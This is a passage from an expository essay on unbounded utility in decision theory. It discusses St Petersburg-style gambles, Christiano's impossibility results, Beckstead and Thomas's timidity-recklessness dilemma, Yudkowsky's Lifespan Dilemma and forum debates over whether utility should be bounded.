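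The argument assumes that she takes infinitely many possibilities seriously, that someone can provide prizes of any utility, and that she judges each bet separately. If utility has an upper limit, the series of bets has to stop. For example, if no prize can exceed 100, Bet 4 is impossible because it would need a prize of 158. The first three bets leave her a real chance of winning 62.

McGee grants that nobody can make infinitely many bets, but thinks it would be surprising if people could be rational only because they make finitely many choices. A woman offered the whole package at once can see that she would lose 1 in every case, and refuse it. But if she may take as many bets as she likes, ten are better than nine and eleven better than ten, so she has no best place to stop, just as Demski's agent had no best day to push the button if waiting brought a benefit.

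One reader of the essay compares the bets to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems infinitely large or infinitely negative depending on how we group the terms. Nobody concludes from this that there is a largest number. Similarly, adding each row of the table first gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, while adding each column first gives −1. On this view, McGee has shown only that some infinite packages have no expected utility.

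### Christiano's impossibility results

That reply assumes that the problem comes from adding up utilities. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a post by the researcher Paul Christiano, derives contradictions without adding up any. Its first result doesn't even require preferences to be complete or transitive. It rests on three assumptions.

- Antisymmetry: nobody prefers A to B and also B to A.
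- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. Christiano expresses this with a baseline outcome X₀ and better outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄ and so on. Each of these is worse than an even chance of the next one and otherwise X₀.
- Dominance: if we replace every part of a mixture with something better, the mixture gets better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

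Suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of X₀, a 1/4 chance of X₁, a 1/8 chance of X₂, and so on. A second lottery replaces each of these prizes with an even chance of the next prize or X₀. Every replacement is an improvement, so by Dominance the second lottery is better. But the second lottery still gives a 1/2 chance of X₀, and it gives every other prize half the original chance of the prize before it, which equals that prize's own original chance. The two lotteries are therefore identical, so the lottery is better than itself.

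A defender of unbounded utility might give up Dominance, but Christiano's second result uses a weaker condition. If every lottery in a mixture is better than some outcome, the mixture is better than that outcome too, and if every lottery is worse, so is the mixture. This result requires outcomes that are arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose X₀ has a utility of 0, and a lottery has chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on of outcomes with utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on. If we pair the first outcome with the second and the third with the fourth, the pairs contribute 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4 and 9/8 − 27/16 = −9/16, and every later pair is also negative. So the lottery is worse than X₀. If we instead set the first outcome aside and pair the second with the third, we get 1/2, then −3/4 + 9/8 = 3/8, and every later pair is also positive. So the lottery is also better than X₀.

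Christiano later became more sympathetic to giving up both of these conditions, and added a version of the argument that uses another principle, that a mixture of lotteries each exactly as good as X₀ must itself be as good as X₀. Utilities of 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on then lead to the same problem. If we pair consecutive prizes starting with the first, every pair cancels exactly, but if we start with the second, the first prize is left over as a pure gain.

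### Keeping utility unbounded

Christiano thinks bounding utility is by far the easiest way to avoid the problems that unbounded utility causes. But he points out that unbounded utility is a claim about what somebody wants, so it isn't clear that we can reject it because of those problems. Someone who would always like to live longer, however long she has lived, doesn't seem to be making a logical mistake.

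All the proofs use gambles whose expected utility is infinite or undefined, so someone with an unbounded utility function could avoid the contradictions by ranking only gambles with finite expected utility. One reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* imagines someone who values each planet in the universe at 1 and has a credence of 1/2ⁿ that there are exactly n planets. Her utility function is unbounded, but her expected utility is only 2. Under this restriction, she can still mix any finite number of gambles and update on evidence, as a reader of Christiano's post observes.

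This requires her credences to fall faster than the utilities rise, and they may not. Suppose her initial credence in a hypothesis depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Short programs can describe enormous numbers, so her credence falls far more slowly than the numbers grow. The same reader thinks every unbounded computable utility function then leads to something like a St Petersburg game. Christiano says his own beliefs about how many happy people there might be seem to diverge in this way. If so, the excluded gambles include the ones he actually faces.

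A stricter rule admits only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Christiano objects that even if every gamble a person faces satisfies this rule, her parents' choice about how to raise her may not. If she might face any of infinitely many decisions, that choice already had infinitely many possible outcomes.

In Savage's theory, Toulet and later Wakker replaced P7 with weaker conditions that allow unbounded utility. Wakker's condition requires, roughly, that a strict preference survive if we cut off the extreme prizes far enough out. The planets example passes this kind of test. If we count any number of planets above 10 as 10, the expected utility is 1.998, and raising the cut-off brings it as close to 2 as we like. In the St Petersburg game, capping the prizes at their toss-10 level gives 11 and capping them at their toss-20 level gives 21, so the value grows without limit as the cap rises.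 *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, by contrast, allows an act's unbounded part to give it extra value beyond its expected utility. The paper calls this a "bubble" in preferences and uses a further continuity axiom to remove it.

Someone who also wants to rank the St Petersburg gambles can compare them state by state. Act g yields 2 more than f if the first toss is heads and the same otherwise, so g is better by 1 on average. This ranking is surely right, although it violates P7. But the method cannot rank two independent St Petersburg gambles, because the difference between their payouts has no average.

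Another approach is to give up Continuity. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) assigns expected values to gambles like this using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitesimal numbers as well as the ordinary ones. Some infinite values are then larger than others, and two gambles can differ in value by an infinite amount. Continuity fails because mixing a finite prize with any ordinary chance of an infinite one gives an infinite expected value, so no such mixture is worse than a finite prize. We would have to allow infinitesimal chances to keep the axiom. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) looks for Savage-style axioms that would support such a theory.

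However, giving up Continuity isn't enough. The St Petersburg gamble still has a higher value than each of its prizes, so infinite mixtures still violate Dominance. Christiano says that extending the numbers avoids none of his contradictions. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), another recent treatment of unbounded gambles, starts from a given utility scale, so it doesn't address whether reasonable preferences could produce an unbounded one.

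### What a bound costs

Beckstead and Thomas describe a person on her deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket's chance of working is below one in 10²¹.

How far she goes depends on her utility function. In each of these cases, dying tonight has a utility of 0.

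| Utility of n more years | Swaps she accepts | Years on her ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | all of them | no limit | falls towards zero |
| ln(1 + n) | about 1,000 | about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| n/(n + 100) | 5 | 100,000 | 99.5% |

The logarithm protects her only if the devil adds one zero with each swap. If he doubled the number of zeros each time, she would again accept every offer, as in Menger's game. Only the third function is bounded, with an upper limit of 1. Her choices under it look sensible, but once she has 100,000 years for certain, she won't accept an extra risk of one in a thousand, no matter how many years she could gain.

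Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has at least one of three problems: timidity, recklessness or intransitive preferences. A theory is timid if there is some slight loss of probability that no increase in the prize can make up for. If a theory is not timid, a big enough prize can always justify the next slight loss, so a finite number of steps takes us from certainty to a probability as small as we like. If preferences are also transitive, a tiny chance of some huge prize is better than the sure thing we started with, so the theory is reckless. Under expected utility theory, recklessness about a good means that its utility has no upper limit, and timidity means that it has one.

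A bounded utility function makes a person nearly indifferent between very large goods. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years bring her utility extremely close to its upper limit. One gamble gives her 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra years add so little utility that one second of misery can outweigh them, so she should choose the first gamble. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* suspects that there is no good place for the limit. A limit low enough to affect ordinary decisions looks like an inability to appreciate large numbers, and one high enough to avoid that makes no practical difference.

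The value of an action can also depend on distant events. Suppose the utility of a world with n good lives is n/(n + 10 billion). Adding a billion good lives to an empty universe raises utility by 0.09. If a trillion good lives have already been lived in remote galaxies, adding the same billion raises it by only about 0.00001. Beckstead and Thomas find it hard to believe that helping people here matters thousands of times less because things went well far away and long ago. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines this argument, which relies on the principle that we should ignore whatever we can't affect. That principle itself leads to contradictions when St Petersburg gambles are possible.

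The same dependence can make a bounded theory favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians describe an equally good past but can't rule out that earlier generations faked the records. If the records are true, the world's utility is already close to its upper bound, and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. The theory may therefore rank a policy that helps a few people only if the records are false above one that helps everyone alive only if they are true.

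A lower limit on utility seems harder to accept than an upper one. Arguably, the ten-billionth happy year adds less than the first, but later years of suffering don't seem less bad than earlier ones. Someone whose utility had a lower limit might accept vastly more suffering in exchange for a slightly smaller chance of suffering at all. A limit at either end would also rule out the unbounded desirabilities that would make credences unique in Jeffrey's theory.

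Buchak's risk function doesn't remove the choice between timidity and recklessness. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance counts for only one in 10¹², but if utility is unbounded, some prize is still large enough to make up for that. Another proposal, ignoring outcomes whose probability is below some threshold, makes the advice depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. "Ten more years of happy life" may have a probability of 1/2, but each specific way of spending those years may fall below the threshold, and ignoring all of them would make the ten years worthless. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by discounting the best and worst parts of a gamble's range of results instead of single outcomes. But then creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

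Unbounded utility raises a further problem if infinite goods are possible. A reckless person prefers a tiny chance of some vast but finite number of happy years to a century for certain. An infinite number of years is better still, so she must also prefer the same tiny chance of living forever to the century. This holds for any chance above zero and any finite alternative, so she would choose the century only if eternal life were proved impossible.

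Beckstead and Thomas consider the violations of dominance a serious objection to recklessness, but they don't endorse timidity either. They object to a bound mostly because the choices it implies are hard to accept, whereas Christiano objects that unbounded utility leads to contradictions. This difference favours a bound for anyone who wants to rank every gamble she can describe. Someone willing to leave the St Petersburg gambles unranked can keep unbounded utility, as long as none of her own prospects is such a gamble.

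## Whether putting every difficulty into the utility function makes it unbounded

A defender of expected utility can add frustration, fairness, manners and risk to the description of an outcome, with no obvious place to stop. When people call the resulting utility function "unbounded", they can mean any of three different things.

### Values, features and content

In the standard sense, a utility function is unbounded if its values lack an upper limit, a lower limit, or both. Menger, Savage and Christiano were concerned with this sense. "Unbounded" can also mean that the list of features that may matter to a person never ends. Bradley's remark that no real agent can list every feature of an outcome concerns this list. People also use the word to mean that nothing restricts what a person may care about. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adopts this policy, and Raiffa and Tversky were complaining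 about such freedom, not about large numbers. We can distinguish the three claims by calling the values unbounded, the list endless and the content unrestricted.

A utility function can be bounded even if it covers an endless list of features. Suppose a woman cares about infinitely many features, the first worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. An outcome with all of them has a utility of only 1. Yet a single feature, such as years of life, is enough to make utility unbounded if every year adds 1. Allowing anything to count as part of an outcome doesn't require large numbers either. Any set of choices can be made to maximise utility by adding the menu to the description of each option, and this takes only the utilities 0 and 1.

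### Concerns with a limited cost

None of the parties to the dispute works through the cases that follow, but the calculations are simple. Start with a concern that can lower the utility of an outcome by at most k:

u(x, r) = w(x) − kr

Here w(x) is the utility of outcome x without the concern, and r is the strength of the concern, from 0 to 1. If w lies between 0 and 11, as it did for the prizes in the Allais urn, and frustration can lower utility by up to 10, then u lies between −10 and 11. If w has no upper limit, neither does u, since u is never more than 10 below w. The same reasoning applies to a lower limit, so u is bounded exactly when w is.

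We can add fairness and manners in the same way. A bounded function stays bounded when we add finitely many such concerns, or infinitely many if their maximum reductions in utility have a finite sum.

A loss of utility that is limited in one decision may still build up over a life. Ramsey's outcomes are whole courses of the world, and someone might face any number of choices in one of them. If each choice can leave her with regret that lowers her utility by up to k, and old regrets never fade, then n choices can lower it by nk, which grows without limit as n increases. If each new regret hurts her 10% less than the one before, the total stays below 10k. So we can't tell whether her utility is bounded without knowing how her regrets add up.

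### Goods that accumulate

Years and lives can accumulate in the same way. If every year counts equally, the utility of n years is n times some constant, so the function is unbounded. Making later years count for less may not make it bounded. If the nth year is worth 1/n, a million years are worth about 14 and 10¹⁰⁰ years about 231, but the total eventually passes any number. But if the first year is worth 1 and each later year is worth 90% of the one before, the total never reaches 10.

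In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a series of offers designed to tempt even people who value later years much less than earlier ones. A customer has an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years, and otherwise dies within an hour. The seller offers to replace the number of years with 10 raised to the power of that number, in return for one millionth of her chance of survival. Even if her utility is the base-10 logarithm of her lifespan, it rises from 10 billion to 10^(10^10), so she accepts. After about 2.3 billion such deals, her chance of surviving the hour is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

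A slower-growing function would protect her from these particular offers. Her lifespan is written as a tower of tens that starts with three layers and gains one with each deal. Suppose her utility is the number of layers. With n layers, she accepts if 0.999999 × (n + 1) is greater than n, so only while n is below 999,999. She therefore stops after about a million deals, with a 29% chance of survival. But Yudkowsky's seller has another offer, which replaces a ten-layer tower with one whose number of layers is itself a ten-layer tower of tens. This reduces her chance of survival by only one part in ten billion, so she accepts. As with the devil's offers of extra years, only a bound on her utility would protect her from every such series.

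In *Lifespan Dilemma*, steven0461 and Yudkowsky (2013) write that keeping a probable long life seems appealing no matter how long the alternative is. Yudkowsky credits the underlying argument to Wei Dai, who used it against unbounded utility, and admits that the dilemma confuses him. In a reader's parody of the offer, the customer asks whether she may kill herself if she loses her lust for life, and the seller says no. The parody shows that "every year counts equally" is an assumption about what the years will be like and how much she wants them. If her utility is unbounded because every year counts equally, it would be unbounded even if she never felt regret and didn't care about fairness.

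### Outcomes that name their lottery

The most extreme redescription adds the whole lottery to each of its outcomes, so that "£1000" becomes "£1000 from C" or "£1000 from D". Let V be any function that ranks lotteries by giving them numbers. We can assign the value of a lottery L to everything that might result from it:

u(x, L) = V(L)

The expected utility of L is then V(L) multiplied by the sum of L's probabilities, which is 1, so maximising expected utility reproduces the ranking we started with, whatever it was. For example, Buchak's rule gave the four Allais options A, B, D and C values of 0.40, 0.43, 9.87 and 10. If we give "£0 from D", "£1000 from D" and "£1200 from D" a utility of 9.87 each, the ordinary expected utility of D is also 9.87.

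Values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would do just as well. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, changing the spacing in this way would change how the person ranks mixtures of the outcomes. But no lottery can mix "£1000 from C" with "£1000 from D". If we tried to construct one and called it E, its results would be "£1000 from E". Since there are no mixtures to get wrong, any increasing function of V describes the person equally well. One such function is

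V/(1 + |V|)

which always lies between −1 and 1. It turns the four values into 0.29, 0.30, 0.908 and 0.909. We can also go the other way. If V takes values from 0 up to 1, coming as close to 1 as we like without reaching it, then V/(1 − V) puts the lotteries in the same order and has no upper limit. Whether the utility function is bounded is now a matter of convention, like the choice of zero and unit.

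The proofs that utility must be bounded don't apply if the description of every consequence includes the act that produced it. Savage's axioms lead to a bound by comparing two acts that yield the same consequences unless the first toss is heads, but under this description the two acts have no consequences in common. Someone could therefore value the St Petersburg game the same as £20 for certain without contradicting herself. But the theory gives her no reason to value the game at £20 rather than any other amount, because the utilities are simply set to match V, which is already fixed.

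Pettigrew's translation of Buchak's rule gives a less artificial example. The translation multiplies the utility of each prize by a number that depends on the lottery. With the risk function r(p) = p², this multiplier is never more than 2, so a bounded utility function stays bounded. But someone who loves long shots might have the risk function r(p) = √p. Suppose she assigns a utility of 1 to winning a particular prize and 0 to winning nothing.

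| Chance of the prize | Value of the ticket to her | Utility of the prize when it comes from this ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The utilities in the last column have no upper limit, although her original utilities never exceeded 1, so putting an attitude to risk into the outcomes does make the utility function unbounded in this case. The lack of a limit does no harm, because the prize has a utility of 1,000 only when her chance of getting it is one in a million. To build a St Petersburg game, we would have to offer "the prize from a one-in-a-million ticket" at much better odds, which is impossible. We can also describe the same choices with utilities between 0 and 1 by using u(x, L) = V(L) instead.

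Even when nothing else restricts the content, a person can have a desire that no utility function represents. An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* concerns someone who wants not to maximise expected utility, wants less strongly to avoid pain, and wonders whether to bang their head against a wall. Suppose failing to maximise is worth 2 and pain is worth −1. If only keeping still maximises expected utility, it is worth 0 and banging is worth −1 + 2 = 1, so banging maximises it instead. If only banging maximises it, banging is worth −1 and keeping still is worth 2, so keeping still maximises it instead. If both maximise it, they must be worth the same, but banging is worth −1 and keeping still 0. No assignment is consistent, even though the numbers are small. The lottery labels avoided this circularity because V was given before the utilities.

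### A bounded equivalent in Jeffrey's theory

In Jeffrey's theory, a similar freedom exists even if outcomes don't name the lotteries they come from. Suppose a woman divides the possibilities into an endless series of cells, exactly one of which is true. She gives cell n a credence of 1/2ⁿ and a desirability of 1.5ⁿ, so her desirabilities have no upper limit. The desirability of T, the proposition that is certainly true, is

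0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 3.

We can now apply Bolker's transformation with a = 1, b = 0 and c = d = 1/4. It is a permitted one, since ad − bc is 1/4, cU(T) + d is 1, and all the new credences are positive. It gives

P′ = P(U + 1)/4

U′ = 4U/(U + 1)

and U′ is always below 4, because U/(U + 1) is always below 1.

| Cell | Old credence | Old desirability | New credence | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
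| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.20 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.375 | 0.14 | 3.09 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 57.7 | 0.014 | 3.93 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 3,325 | 0.00079 | 3.999 |

Each cell has the same product of credence and desirability in both descriptions. In the first, cell 20 is wonderful, but she gives it a chance of less than one in a million. In the second, it is hardly better than cell 10, but she thinks it about 800 times as likely as in the first. Her preferences among propositions fit both descriptions. Whenever desirabilities have a lower limit, there is an equivalent description in which they are bounded, because we can choose a positive c small enough to keep all the credences positive, and the new desirabilities then stay below a/c.

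No bounded description would fit if her desirabilities were unbounded in both directions. Joyce's comparisons of belief can also settle which description is right. Suppose she doesn't care how some coin lands, so that ten heads in a row is exactly as desirable as T and keeps its credence of 1/1024 under either description. If she thinks cell 10 is just as likely as ten heads in a row, only the unbounded description is right.

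### Caring about every life

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum, have debated whether utilities can be unbounded. One argues that preferences come first and a utility function only encodes them, so nobody can choose an unbounded function and then complain about the paradoxes. On this view, we should start with conditions that reasonable preferences must meet, and if these cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes, they imply that utility is bounded. The contributor accepts that someone could consistently keep an unbounded utility function by not applying it to such gambles, but thinks this would be silly.

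The contributor attributes the opposing view to Yudkowsky, who reportedly argued that total utilitarianism needs unbounded utility if a universe can contain any number of people, because it counts every good life as adding to the value of the world. Defenders of this view say that the utility function "isn't up for grabs". They argue that someone who cares about something without limit would gain nothing by switching to a bounded function, because she would then be pursuing something other than what she wants. The contributor replies that it is preferences that aren't up for grabs, and that idealised preferences still have to be consistent.

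A separate discussion on the forum shows that caring about every life doesn't by itself require unbounded utility. If n good lives have a utility of 1 − 1/n², each further life makes the world better, but the utility never reaches 1. But ten lives for certain have a utility of 0.99, while a 90% chance of any larger number and a 10% chance of none has an expected utility below 0.9. Someone with this function would therefore choose the ten certain lives over the 10% risk of having none, however many lives the gamble offered.

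A participant suggests adding a term to the utility function for the proportion of the possible good that is achieved. Suppose this term supplies half of the utility, and a universe has room for an enormous number of lives. Ten lives for certain have a utility of about 0.495, while a 90% chance of filling the universe has an expected utility of 0.9. An agent with this utility function now takes the gamble, and her utility is still bounded. In this example, adding a concern to the utility function makes a bound easier to accept.

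Participants also discuss a remark they attribute to Yudkowsky, that he would never choose an 80.0001% chance of living N years over an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex of years, however large N was. (A googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰.) If the utility of finite lives approaches 1 and living forever is worth 1, then for a large enough N the first option is worth almost 0.800001. The second is worth slightly less, because a googolplex of years is worth less than 1, so he would have to choose the first. But if living forever is worth 2, the second option is worth more than 1.6 and he can always choose it. The preference therefore requires either unbounded utility or an extra value for living forever that no finite life approaches.

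Some readers question the demand for consistency. One asks why a consistent moral system that leaves out part of what we want is better than an inconsistent one that leaves out nothing. Others reply that people have to make choices, and that a consistent system lets them prove things about what it recommends. But having to make choices doesn't seem to require consistency, since people with inconsistent preferences make choices all the time.

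Another reader takes the bound as evidence against the axioms that imply it, and compares them to Euclid's axioms, which seemed obvious until physicists found that they don't hold for physical space. This reader also argues that we need no preferences about gambles we can't face, and that nobody has the resources to offer a St Petersburg game. The defender of the bound answers that such a game might arise in nature, and that it could turn out to be possible.

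A reader makes a more precise proposal, which is to choose the person's initial credences so that her expected utility stays finite, as in the planets example, whatever she learns. Suppose she gives each positive whole number n a credence of 2/3ⁿ, and the utility if n is the true number is 2ⁿ. Her expected utility is 4. It rises to 6.4 if she learns that n is even and falls to 3.2 if she learns that n is odd. No evidence can make it infinite, because learning something she gave a credence of e can multiply her expected utility by at most 1/e. The defender of the bound concedes that this might work.

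One participant suggests assuming that some bound exists without saying what it is. We would then prefer one option to another if the first is better under every sufficiently high bound. This rule ranks two St Petersburg games that differ only in their first prize, but it can still favour long shots at huge prizes. A one-in-a-billion chance of a prize with a utility of 10¹² has an expected utility of 1,000 under every bound above 10¹². The participant accepts this consequence, but most people who want a bound want it so that they can refuse such gambles.

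### Utility fitted after the fact

A different complaint comes from ergodicity economics, in which Peters ranks gambles by how fast wealth grows if a player repeats them. In the discussion beneath *On The Independence Axiom*, its author complains that in standard economics the utility function is "a free parameter fitted to behavior". The essay also makes the familiar objection that Independence is empty if outcomes can be redescribed freely. Both complaints are about the lack of limits on what can be included. They are justified when an outcome's description includes the lottery that produced it, since V can then be anything, but they have less force against a fixed penalty for frustration or unfairness.

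The essay would derive the utility curve from the way wealth changes. Suppose each round of a bet raises a player's wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%, with equal probability. Her expected wealth grows by 5% a round, but one win and one loss leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had. Someone who maximises long-run growth refuses the bet. A reader answers that this person has logarithmic utility. An expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of her final wealth satisfies Independence, and she also refuses the bet because the average of the logarithms of 1.5 and 0.6 is negative.

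The author replies that the growth rule and logarithmic utility agree only when gains and losses multiply wealth. If each round adds or subtracts a fixed sum, the growth rule selects the option with the highest average payout. For example, a woman who owns £100 can bet on a fair coin to win £60 or lose £50. The average gain is £5, so she accepts the bet under the growth rule. With logarithmic utility, the bet is only as good as having √(160 × 50), or about £89, so she refuses. If she owned £10,000, the bet would be as good as having about £10,005 with logarithmic utility, and she would accept it under both rules.

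The reader argues that the rules disagree only when the stakes are large compared with a person's wealth, and that caution is then the better policy for someone who wants her wealth to grow. This seems right for the woman with £100, who would have nothing left after two losses and would have to borrow to keep betting.

The author denies that a single utility function over final wealth can represent the growth rule, since the rule uses a logarithm for one process and a straight line for another. We could include the process in the outcome, so that "£160 from a bet with fixed stakes" and "£160 from a bet that compounds" have different utilities, but the author objects that the theory would then fit by definition. But if we know in advance how the bets work, we can predict the curve before we see any choices, which we can't do with an arbitrary V. Fixing the curve in this way doesn't make it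 bounded, since the logarithm has no upper or lower limit, and neither does a straight line if wealth can rise or fall without limit.
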